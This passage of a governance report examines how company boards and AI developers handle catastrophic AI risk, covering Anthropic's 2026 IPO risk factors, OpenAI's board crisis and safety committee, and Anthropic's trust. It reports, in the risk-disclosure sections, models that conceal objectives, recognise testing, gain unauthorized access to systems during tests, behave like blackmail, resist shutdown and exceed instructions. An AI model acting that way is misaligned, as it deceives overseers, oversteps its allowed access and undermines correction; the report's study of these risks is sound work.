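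A company that missed these dates would break a promise to the president but not the law, so the lapse alone would probably not support an oversight claim. An auditor's report could have more legal effect than the Accord. If an outside auditor told directors that the company's safety controls did not work, the directors could hardly argue later that they had received no warning. This depends on the report reaching the board and on the auditors having standards to measure against. Those standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

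### Disclosure and control rules for other companies

Companies that only use AI face no equivalent law on catastrophic risk. In the United States, the SEC's general rules on risk factors and board oversight apply but do not mention AI. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports in *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) that the SEC expects companies' AI disclosures to be specific, verifiable and free of hype.

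The SEC's lawsuits have been about hype too. Between 2000 and January 2026, it brought 23 AI-related cases in federal court, according to Bloomberg Government. Most were about fake share offerings or promotional schemes, and only three involved public companies, all small. A large company therefore has more reason to worry about overstating its AI products than about failing to disclose a remote danger.

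In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee proposed that companies disclose what they mean by AI, how the board oversees its use, if it does, and how AI materially affects their operations and customers. The SEC does not have to follow the committee's advice, and the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, argued that existing principles already cover new technologies. The proposal would help with the third step of registering a risk, since most US companies do not yet disclose whether their board oversees AI. It would add little about catastrophic risks, because it concerns a company's own use of AI.

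Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, boards should carry out a robust assessment of the company's emerging risks. For financial years that began in 2026 or later, they should also declare in the annual report whether the company's "material controls" were effective at the end of the year, and describe any that were not. Most companies will publish their first declarations in 2027. The code works by "comply or explain", so a company may depart from it if it gives reasons.

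A director who signs such a declaration has good reason to ask for evidence first. But the board decides which controls are material, and the declaration covers controls, not the size of the risks. If a retailer keeps manual backups in case an AI-driven cyberattack disables its payment systems, its board could test and report on those backups. If the company has simply accepted the risk of an AI catastrophe, it has no control to test, and its declaration could still be entirely favourable.

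### Guidance for directors

Professional bodies give directors more detailed guidance than the law does, mostly about how their own company uses AI. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) made ten recommendations in *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom* (2024). They include reviewing which committee oversees technology, deciding which choices belong to the board and which to managers, and setting aside time to discuss the future. Those discussions could include an AI upheaval, but none of the ten recommendations is about catastrophe.

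COSO, whose framework shapes many companies' risk registers, recommends in *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a senior executive lead the company's AI programme, that staff assess the risks of each AI model and that managers combine the results into an overall view. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2024), written with the University of Technology Sydney, sets out eight elements of good governance, including clear responsibilities, skills, controls, consultation with the people affected, and monitoring. None of the eight is specifically about extreme events.

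This advice suits the problems most companies have had so far, such as a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that gives customers false information. It is less suitable for a transformative risk because it starts with the company's own AI models. The danger in the analyst's memo comes from models that other companies build and her company's customers buy, so staff won't find it by assessing their own models. A retailer that uses no AI could complete the whole exercise and still be ruined if AI caused employment to collapse.

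Law firms link their AI advice to the oversight duty. Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) tells directors that they must implement and monitor systems for governing AI, particularly when AI is a "mission-critical" risk to the business. After the Delaware cases, this is sensible protection against lawsuits. But directors could follow the advice fully by setting up a committee and a quarterly report, without discussing what they would do in a disaster.

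### Schuett's proposals for AI developers

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) as guidance for AI developers. It adapts a framework that banks and other companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The staff who build and release AI models form the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Specialists in risk, law and compliance form the second line, and they advise and challenge the first. Internal auditors form the third line, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board rather than to the chief executive.

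Suppose a developer's researchers test whether a new model can help make a biological weapon, and judge it safe. The risk team approves the result and the chief executive tells the board. An internal auditor might then discover that the researchers had tested an earlier, less capable version. Without the auditor, the directors would have heard only that the model was safe, much as Blue Bell's directors heard about the good audit but not about the listeria.

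Schuett developed the case for internal audit in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). He argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and that developers did not seem to follow other industries' best practices for managing risk. Internal auditors could find measures that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and take reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledged that they slow a company down, that executives can gain influence over them, and that they are useful only if they know enough to recognise a bad practice. People who understand both auditing and frontier AI are scarce.

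The New York Stock Exchange already requires listed companies to have internal auditors, who usually review accounts and financial controls. Schuett proposes extending their work to safety tests and release decisions. The EU's code of practice now divides roles in a similar way, so developers that signed it have some commitment to the idea.

Many British banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 crisis, and a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the system had created a misplaced sense of security. The staff who took the risks had more status than those who were supposed to challenge them. An AI developer could easily have the same problem if its best-paid researchers build the models and its auditors depend on them to explain how the models work. It is also easier for auditors to check whether a test took place than whether it was the right test.

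## How AI developers describe catastrophe to investors

The two large studies of annual reports recorded no company that warned of an AI catastrophe. The clearest such warning is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed publicly on 26 October, before its initial public offering. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

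The warning appears in an unusually long list of risk factors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of them in Anthropic's 335-page filing. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, included 38 pages of risk factors in the filing of more than 250 pages for its June listing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's section at about 69,800 words, which would take almost five hours to read at 240 words a minute. When Meta went public, its section was 15,600 words.

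The length of a company's risk factors is a poor measure of how seriously it takes catastrophe. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words of them. Only a small part of Anthropic's list is about catastrophe. Much of it covers ordinary business trouble, such as slower growth, losing key staff, depending on a few large customers, and local opposition to data centres.

### What Anthropic warned of

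ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's central sentence on catastrophe in full. In it, Anthropic says that people within the company, other researchers, regulators, policymakers and the industry have raised concerns that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could threaten humanity if developed and run without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic considered the danger greatest if someone misuses, copies or weaponizes the systems, or lets them act with a high degree of autonomy.

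Anthropic then described how an AI system could cause harm that no one intended. Its designers might specify the wrong objective, or it might act to preserve itself. It could then "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

The company was more direct about weapons. It wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons, and that it expects future models to have these abilities too.

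Another warning, from Anthropic and quoted by Nolan, is that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". This is a serious problem for a board. Suppose a developer's directors see a chart in which the share of safety tests that its models pass rises from 90% to 99% in a year. The models may have become safer, or they may have learned to recognise when they are being tested. The directors cannot tell which from the chart, and the second explanation is more likely if the models are more capable.

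Reuters had reviewed a draft of the prospectus in September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, reports that the draft included a similar caution that Anthropic is less able to assess its models' safety when they are aware of being tested. Anthropic also said in the draft that some abilities might be discovered only after it had released a model and serious incidents had followed.

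Some of the warnings describe things that have already happened. Mills reported that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist shutdown.

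Anthropic also covered transformative change, but mostly as a reason to buy the shares. It expects AI to "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater impact than industrialization or electricity. The risk factors mention one possible harm from this, that AI could concentrate wealth and power enough to destabilize world politics. The case for buying the shares is more useful to the bookkeeping company's directors. It shows that a supplier of the AI agents in the analyst's memo expects roughly what she does, and has told investors so in a document it can be sued over.

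### From harm to humanity to harm to shareholders

The SEC's Item 105 covers risks to an investment, so a company that warns of mass harm must explain how that harm would affect its shareholders. Anthropic mostly ended its explanations with some version of "could adversely affect our business". The last column of the table lists the probable effects on the business.

| Event | What happens next | Likely cost to shareholders |
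|---|---|---|
| Any developer's frontier model causes a serious incident | Public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" | New limits on what Anthropic can sell |
| Anthropic's models improve faster than its safety measures | More incidents, and regulators intervene | Fines, delays and lost customers |
| Criminals get past the safeguards on its models | Victims suffer losses and blame Anthropic | Lawsuits and lost trust |
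| Claude misbehaves while doing Anthropic's own coding or research | Flaws enter its systems or its future models | Repairs, and products it cannot safely sell |
| A catastrophe produces enormous claims | Insurers cannot cover them all | Anthropic pays the rest, or goes bankrupt |

In the first row, Anthropic is both a source of the danger and a company exposed to it. The company wrote that an incident could hurt it "even if our own models do not cause such harm". On insurance, the subject of the last row, Nolan quoted the company's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

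Suppose a rival's model disables hospital computers in several countries, patients die, and governments suspend every frontier model for three months. Anthropic would lose about $16.8 billion in sales, based on its third-quarter 2026 revenue as reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It would still have to pay for computing power, including $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, or $3.75 billion over the suspension. Missing such payments could trigger defaults on other agreements, which Anthropic also lists as a risk. But Mowshowitz put the company's cash at $131 billion before the share sale, so it would most likely survive.

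For shareholders, this disaster means a quarter of very poor financial results. The deaths affect their losses only through how governments, courts and customers respond. If the same accident killed ten times as many people but the suspension still lasted three months, investors would lose almost the same amount.

Anthropic's explanation of how a catastrophe would lead to lost revenue does not apply to an existential one, because regulators, courts and customers can only reduce revenue in a functioning society. The explanation fits survivable accidents much better than it fits "existential risks to humanity".

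### Probability, owner and response

Anthropic named the risk, which is the first step in registering it. The second step is to give a probability, a date or a range of possible deaths, but none of the warnings that journalists quoted from the filing does this. The SEC does not require any of these. The central sentence has no names, dates or figures, so it would score zero on Hope and colleagues' measure of specific wording. The account of the break-ins would score higher.

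The dangers are hard even to rank because their descriptions end in stock language. ABC News noted that the roughly 90 pages cover scenarios that could hurt the company's reputation, business, finances and results. That description fits both the loss of a few senior researchers and an AI takeover.

To find out who is responsible for catastrophic risks, investors have to turn to the S-1's governance sections. These describe a trust that generally has the power to elect most of the directors and whose trustees have expertise in AI safety and other fields. From this description, investors can learn who could replace a careless board, but not which executive has to stop a dangerous model.

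Anthropic said more about its response, but much of what it said acknowledged weaknesses. It has safeguards to detect and block misuse and misbehaviour, but it called them "incomplete" and wrote that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". In the September draft, it described safety work as "resource-intensive", said the returns were unclear and gave no figure for its spending. Elsewhere that month, it had disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety.

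That percentage covers only one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work. But an investor could ask for the figure again next year and ask why if it had fallen, which isn't possible with a sentence about concerns that people have raised.

### SpaceX, Alphabet and other companies

SpaceX is the best comparison, because it also builds frontier models and sold shares to the public in the same year under the same rules. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus from June 2026, summarizes about 25 principal risks, of which three are mainly about AI. The first is "complex and evolving U.S. and foreign laws and regulations", the second is the supply of power, water and chips, and the third is that the AI business is new and "subject to integration, execution, competitive and operational risks". The summary mentions "human injury or death" only in connection with rockets and satellites.

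SpaceX came closest to describing catastrophic AI risk to investors when it disclosed the regulatory risks facing xAI. *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (MLex, 2026) reports that these risks include the EU's AI Act, California's law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act. Legislators wrote the two state laws to prevent disasters that kill dozens of people or more. An investor who did not know this would see only a compliance cost and miss that xAI's products fall under laws against catastrophe. SpaceX was more concrete about "Spicy Mode", a setting of its Grok chatbot, which it said brought "heightened risks, including reputational harm" and explicit content.

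The large technology companies file annual reports, which are shorter than prospectuses. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025 has about 14 pages of risk factors. *Item 1A. Risk Factors* opens with the company's dependence on advertising, which brought in more than 70% of its revenue that year.

Microsoft and Alphabet were warning investors about AI well before ChatGPT. Microsoft said in 2018 that "AI algorithms may be flawed", and Alphabet wrote a few months later that AI could raise ethical, technological and legal challenges. These warnings have grown since, but the kinds of harm they describe have changed less. The Maastricht team recorded no warning in Alphabet's, Meta's or Microsoft's reports for 2024 about AI that pursues its own goals.

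Alphabet can reasonably argue that an AI accident is less clearly material to it than to Anthropic, because the accident would threaten a smaller share of its value. Anthropic sells almost nothing but AI, so a ban on frontier models could put it out of business, while Alphabet would still have its advertising. But disclosure then depends on how diversified a company is, even though a dangerous model would be equally dangerous to the public whichever company built it. The argument also works poorly for SpaceX, which told investors that AI made up $26.5 trillion of the $28.5 trillion market it hoped to serve.

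OpenAI could provide a better comparison than any of these. It confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC in June 2026 and said it had not made a final decision on when to go public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The SEC lets companies keep such drafts private until shortly before they start marketing the shares, and OpenAI seems not to have published its draft by early December.

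The wording of OpenAI's risk disclosure will help to show how warnings about existential risk spread between companies. Wilson Sonsini worked on Anthropic's listing, while Cooley and Wachtell worked on OpenAI's, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), an otherwise satirical column. If OpenAI's sentence on existential risk closely resembles Anthropic's, OpenAI's lawyers probably borrowed it. If OpenAI describes different dangers, or the same ones with different evidence, its own staff probably had more of a say.

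### Whether the warning is extreme or too mild

Mills called Anthropic's list "the wildest IPO risk factors in history" and "an unusually candid warning". Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026), a Bloomberg story, called it "unusually exhaustive". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, took nearly the opposite view of the same document. He complained that existential risk "is mentioned briefly only in the passive voice", that Anthropic treated most alignment problems as prosaic, and that it was playing down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

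The central sentence supports Mowshowitz. "Concerns have been raised" leaves open whether Anthropic shares them. The sentence refers to "sufficiently advanced AI systems" rather than Claude, and it presents the danger as depending on someone failing to use appropriate safeguards. A reader could conclude that a careful company has little to worry about.

He is less convincing about the surrounding text. Anthropic wrote in the active voice that its own models have shown abilities useful for weapons, and it admitted that people have got past its safeguards. It also said that its ability to measure alignment may decline, which a normal company would be unlikely to write. These passages describe dangers that could lead to a catastrophe, but Anthropic left readers to connect them to the sentence about humanity.

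The filing differs most from what Anthropic's own people have said elsewhere. The website The State of AI quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, as writing in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He was replying to a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former colleague.

| Subject | Quoted passages of the S-1 | Anthropic's staff elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
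| Chance of extinction | "Concerns have been raised" | Amodei: 10% to 25%. Hubinger: above 10% within a decade |
| Timing | No date | Amodei, September 2026: within 6 to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet |
| Ability to align future models | Measurement of alignment "may decline" | Hubinger: no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" |

Both sides of the dispute are partly right, because Anthropic's filing is extreme next to other companies' filings but milder than what the people who run the company believe. Investors need the second comparison more, since they are trying to learn what management knows. They could have got a clearer estimate from Hubinger's post than from the central sentence of the S-1.

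Mowshowitz also discussed Anthropic's strategy, which may be more informative than the words it uses to describe risk. In his reading, the core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Yet Ortutay quoted a warning that AI's contribution to research could bring progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". An investor who reads both passages learns that Anthropic's business plan involves deliberately taking one of the gravest risks, and that the company sees competition as the reason.

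In its September draft, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Mowshowitz read the October filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

### Warnings as protection against lawsuits

A more cynical explanation is that the warnings mainly protect Anthropic in court. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company for their losses if its registration statement misstates or omits a material fact, even if the mistake was innocent. Directors can also be liable unless they investigated properly. Buyers can recover at most the total offering price, which for Anthropic was a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after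 record IPO* (2026).

With that much at stake, adding another page of warnings takes comparatively little effort. The text is broad and, according to Mowshowitz, repetitive, as a defensive lawyer would want. It also describes past problems as having already happened. The odd phrase "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" makes sense after fraud complaints accused Meta of presenting past misuse of data as a mere possibility.

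Legal protection is only part of the explanation, because SpaceX faced the same law and used less than half as many pages. Anthropic's chief executive had also publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% or more. That created a legal need for the warning, because a prospectus that ignored the subject would have seemed to omit a known risk.

The warnings also create legal risks. They help Anthropic defend itself against shareholders, who can read them before buying stock, but not against the victims of an AI-assisted attack, who would never have agreed to the risk. The victims' lawyers could quote the word "incomplete" to argue that Anthropic knew its safeguards might fail. The warnings would also make it hard for directors to claim they didn't know about the danger if shareholders later sued them in Delaware for ignoring it.

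Before Anthropic filed its S-1, The State of AI argued that the filing would test the company's sincerity about existential risk. It called the subject "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because talking about it set the company apart from its rivals, but officers and directors would now have to sign what they said. Signing is a weaker test of warnings than of optimistic claims, because shareholders sue when a company has promised too much or hidden a danger, and they seldom have grounds to sue when a disaster it warned of never comes.

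A warning could hurt Anthropic only by frightening investors, and the company had some reason to think this harm would be small. Ortutay observed that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. In their letter to shareholders, the founders say they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers", which makes the danger a reason to own the shares.

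The legal explanation accounts well for the list's length and hedged wording. It accounts less well for disclosures that go beyond what a cautious lawyer would include, such as the possibility that alignment will become harder to measure. Sincere belief and self-protection probably both shaped the text. An investor cannot tell them apart from the text alone, and would learn more from what Anthropic does when safety costs it money.

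### What the share sale showed about investors

Investors bought the shares despite the warning. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, including about 24 million from existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), and it valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. The next day the shares opened 34% above the offer price (Euronews, 2026, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*) and closed at just over $97, 17% above it, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

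A danger that threatens every investment equally has almost no effect on the price of any one of them, so the price does not show that investors considered the warning empty.

Suppose investors expect a share to be worth $100 in a year if humanity survives, and they think there is a 10% chance that it will not. On average the share is worth $90 to them. But $100 in government bonds is also worth $90 by the same reasoning, since nobody would be left to collect on the bonds. Selling the share to buy bonds would save them nothing, so they would pay as much for it as people who had never heard of the risk. (The example leaves out interest and people's dislike of uncertainty.)

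If there were instead a 10% chance of a disaster that ruined only Anthropic, the share would still be worth $90 on average but the bonds would keep their full value, so investors should pay about 10% less for the share. The price may well include such a discount for lawsuits, bans and lost customers, but no outsider can tell how large it is. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is equally consistent with a company worth that much with no chance of ruin and a company with a 10% chance of ruin that would be worth $1.67 trillion if it avoids ruin.

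The timing also makes it hard to tell how investors reacted to the risk factors. Amodei had been talking about extinction for years and Reuters had quoted the draft in September, so buyers in November had already heard the warnings. The public S-1 also included the company's detailed finances, which would have hidden any reaction to the risk factors. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and few of them are likely to have read the risk factors in full.

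The effect of revenue news on Anthropic's value is easier to trace. Mowshowitz noted that prediction markets' estimate of that value fell by about 4% when third-quarter sales disappointed. Now that the shares trade every day, the effect of safety news can be measured in a similar way. If a rival's model caused a serious accident and Anthropic's shares fell much further than the rest of the market, investors would be acting on the sequence described in the S-1, in which another company's incident causes a backlash that reduces Anthropic's sales. If the shares rose, investors would be betting that customers would move to Anthropic, which had warned them.

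## Who decides at AI developers when safety and business conflict

A company can name a danger in its prospectus without disclosing who would stop a model that posed it. Who would stop the model depends on the fourth step of registering a risk, which is a decision by the board. The best-documented case is the OpenAI board's dismissal of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023.

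### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a business, and investors in the business had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. The board had six members, including Altman. Four of them voted him out: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

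Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes were working.

The journalist Keach Hagey described two such episodes in *The Optimist*, a 2025 book about Altman. Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had approved three changes to the GPT-4 model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The outside directors learned of this by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting.

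OpenAI's later leaders gave a different account. After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the lawyers found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. OpenAI said that Altman had held the fund as a temporary arrangement and had no financial interest in it.

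The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner complained that the directors could not rely on what the chief executive told them, including about safety, and a lawyer could fairly call that a breakdown in trust. She did not claim that the directors had feared a particular model. But a board that cannot trust reports on safety tests cannot oversee safety, even if no product is yet dangerous. Neither side is neutral, since the new board commissioned the review and published only a summary, while Toner was defending a decision that led to her losing her board seat.

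Altman returned after four days. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) attributes his return to an "unprecedented employee revolt" and heavy pressure from investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the company would have lost almost all its staff if the employees had carried out their threat. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

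Dismissing the chief executive was also a poor way to address the problem that Toner described. A board that wants another month of testing for a model can settle for two weeks, but dismissal leaves no room for compromise. Employees are also less likely to threaten to resign over a delayed product than over the loss of a popular leader. OpenAI's current rules give its overseers the narrower power to delay a release.

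### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only 26% of the business. But under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business.

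The same agreement covers the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Stokel-Walker explains that the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general, who also reviewed the reorganisation, announced a further condition that the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

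Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates, not the committee, then makes the first decision on whether the model is safe enough to release. The framework lets the board reverse that decision.

Suppose the advisory group finds that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and recommends two months of extra work. If Altman agrees, the release is delayed and the committee has nothing to decide. If he overrules the group, the committee has to learn of the disagreement, understand the evidence and act before the release date, which may be days away. How well the committee can use its power to halt a release therefore depends on the information it receives, and the old board complained of receiving poor information.

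The committee also depends on the staff who assess risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders cannot easily check which account is right, but the committee's members should be able to. If the company did spread these specialists among other teams, the committee would have good reason to ask who now has the time and independence to bring it bad news.

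Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, which gives them a conflict of interest. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the problem. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Christiano attends meetings of the business's board but has no vote there.

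### Whether the committee has halted a release

The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, and he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

OpenAI has held back several models since then. In August 2026 it slowed the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*. In September it called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes that decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to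 exceed its instructions to finish a task, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

The Astra decision is good evidence that a bad test result can reach someone with the power to cancel a release. It is not evidence that the board made the decision, because researchers raised the concerns and a manager gave the public explanation. The committee may have had no part in the cancellation, or it may have ordered it privately. Altman may also have acted because he expected the committee to step in if he did not.

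OpenAI could clear up much of this without revealing anything sensitive by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed each year, how many it delayed, and how often it disagreed with the chief executive. If the committee reviewed twenty releases and never disagreed, readers would at least know to ask why.

Jackson gave OpenAI credit for holding the model back but argued that no private company should be responsible for such a decision. His objection applies to the committee as well as to Altman. The committee's members answer to a foundation and, through the agreement, to an attorney general, but the people a dangerous model might harm did not choose them and cannot remove them.

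### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides control between a trust and its founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body of trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, four of seven. The seven founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share gives its owner any of the profits.

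The trust's majority depends on keeping its seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026), names the directors as of 7 October, shortly before the listing.

| Seats | Elected by | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |
| 2 | Holders of common shares | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
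| 1 | Holders of preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi |

The seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned. The trust's four directors could outvote the other three when the board was full, but his departure left three on each side, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie. For about five months, the trust's directors could not have stopped a release that Dario Amodei wanted unless one of the other two directors had joined them. Nothing suggests that such a vote took place. Anthropic filed a new charter with its S-1, but the trust would still lose its majority if one of its seats were empty.

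Even with every seat filled, the trust has much the same weakness as OpenAI's board had in 2023. Its main power is to choose people. If the trustees objected to a model, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected to overrule the chief executive, or replace them with directors who would. That could take weeks, giving employees and investors time to take sides.

Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. The trust is meant to have five, each serving a one-year term. The trustees elect new members, although the founders helped choose the first ones. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports on an appointment made five days before the company filed its S-1. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic says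 in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that having no financial interest helps the trustees balance the public's interests against the stockholders'. This independence protects them from greed but does not give them staff, test results or time.

Outside shareholders can do little if the trustees fail to act. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that investors can enforce the trust agreement in court only if they together hold at least 10% of the relevant votes, have held them for a year and keep them until the case ends. At the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic sold its shares, 10% of the company would cost $150 billion. The required votes would cost less, because some business partners hold non-voting shares, but still more than almost any investor could afford. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but they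 are the parties most likely to have agreed to whatever an outsider would object to.

The law on public benefit corporations doesn't settle these disputes either, because it allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk as an example. Directors of an ordinary company might feel bound to accept a very high price even from a buyer they distrust, while directors of a public benefit corporation can consider other interests. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's directors could defend giving up a profitable release. But experts told ABC News that the company has wide leeway in judging what benefits society, so the directors could also defend approving the release as a public benefit.

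### Who approves a release at Anthropic

Before Anthropic releases a model, its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities, studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to release the model, delay it, restrict access or withhold it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee this work, according to Sharma.

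Management normally has the final say. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, staff prepare a risk report. The chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. Explicit approval from both the board and the trust is required only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

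Suppose a new model could help a skilled biologist make a dangerous virus. If Anthropic argues that its safeguards will stop people from using the model in this way, the two executives can approve the release. If it argues instead that a rival's model already offers the same help, the directors and the trustees have to agree.

The second argument needs the extra check because every developer can make it at the same time. If five companies sell models with the same dangerous ability, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would hardly reduce the danger, because the other four would remain. All five then keep selling, and the danger stays as high as if none of them had considered it. An executive who competes with the other four every day is poorly placed to resist this reasoning.

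The rule has a gap because management, which prepares the report, is the first to decide which argument the report relies on "heavily". A report that spends most of its pages on safeguards and a few on competitors might not need the board's approval, even if the safeguards would look inadequate without the comparison with competitors. Sharma asks who ensures that the company gets the required approvals before it goes ahead, and how management, the board and the trust would resolve a disagreement. To close this gap, the board's committee, rather than the executives, could decide whether a report falls under the rule.

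Outside that one case, no decision is clearly reserved for the board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Directors can still overrule managers, as at any company, but only if they know about the decision.

### The February change to Anthropic's pause commitments

Anthropic has changed its policy on pausing twice in 2026. In 2023 it had promised not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures for them. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. Time reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk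 of catastrophe was significant.

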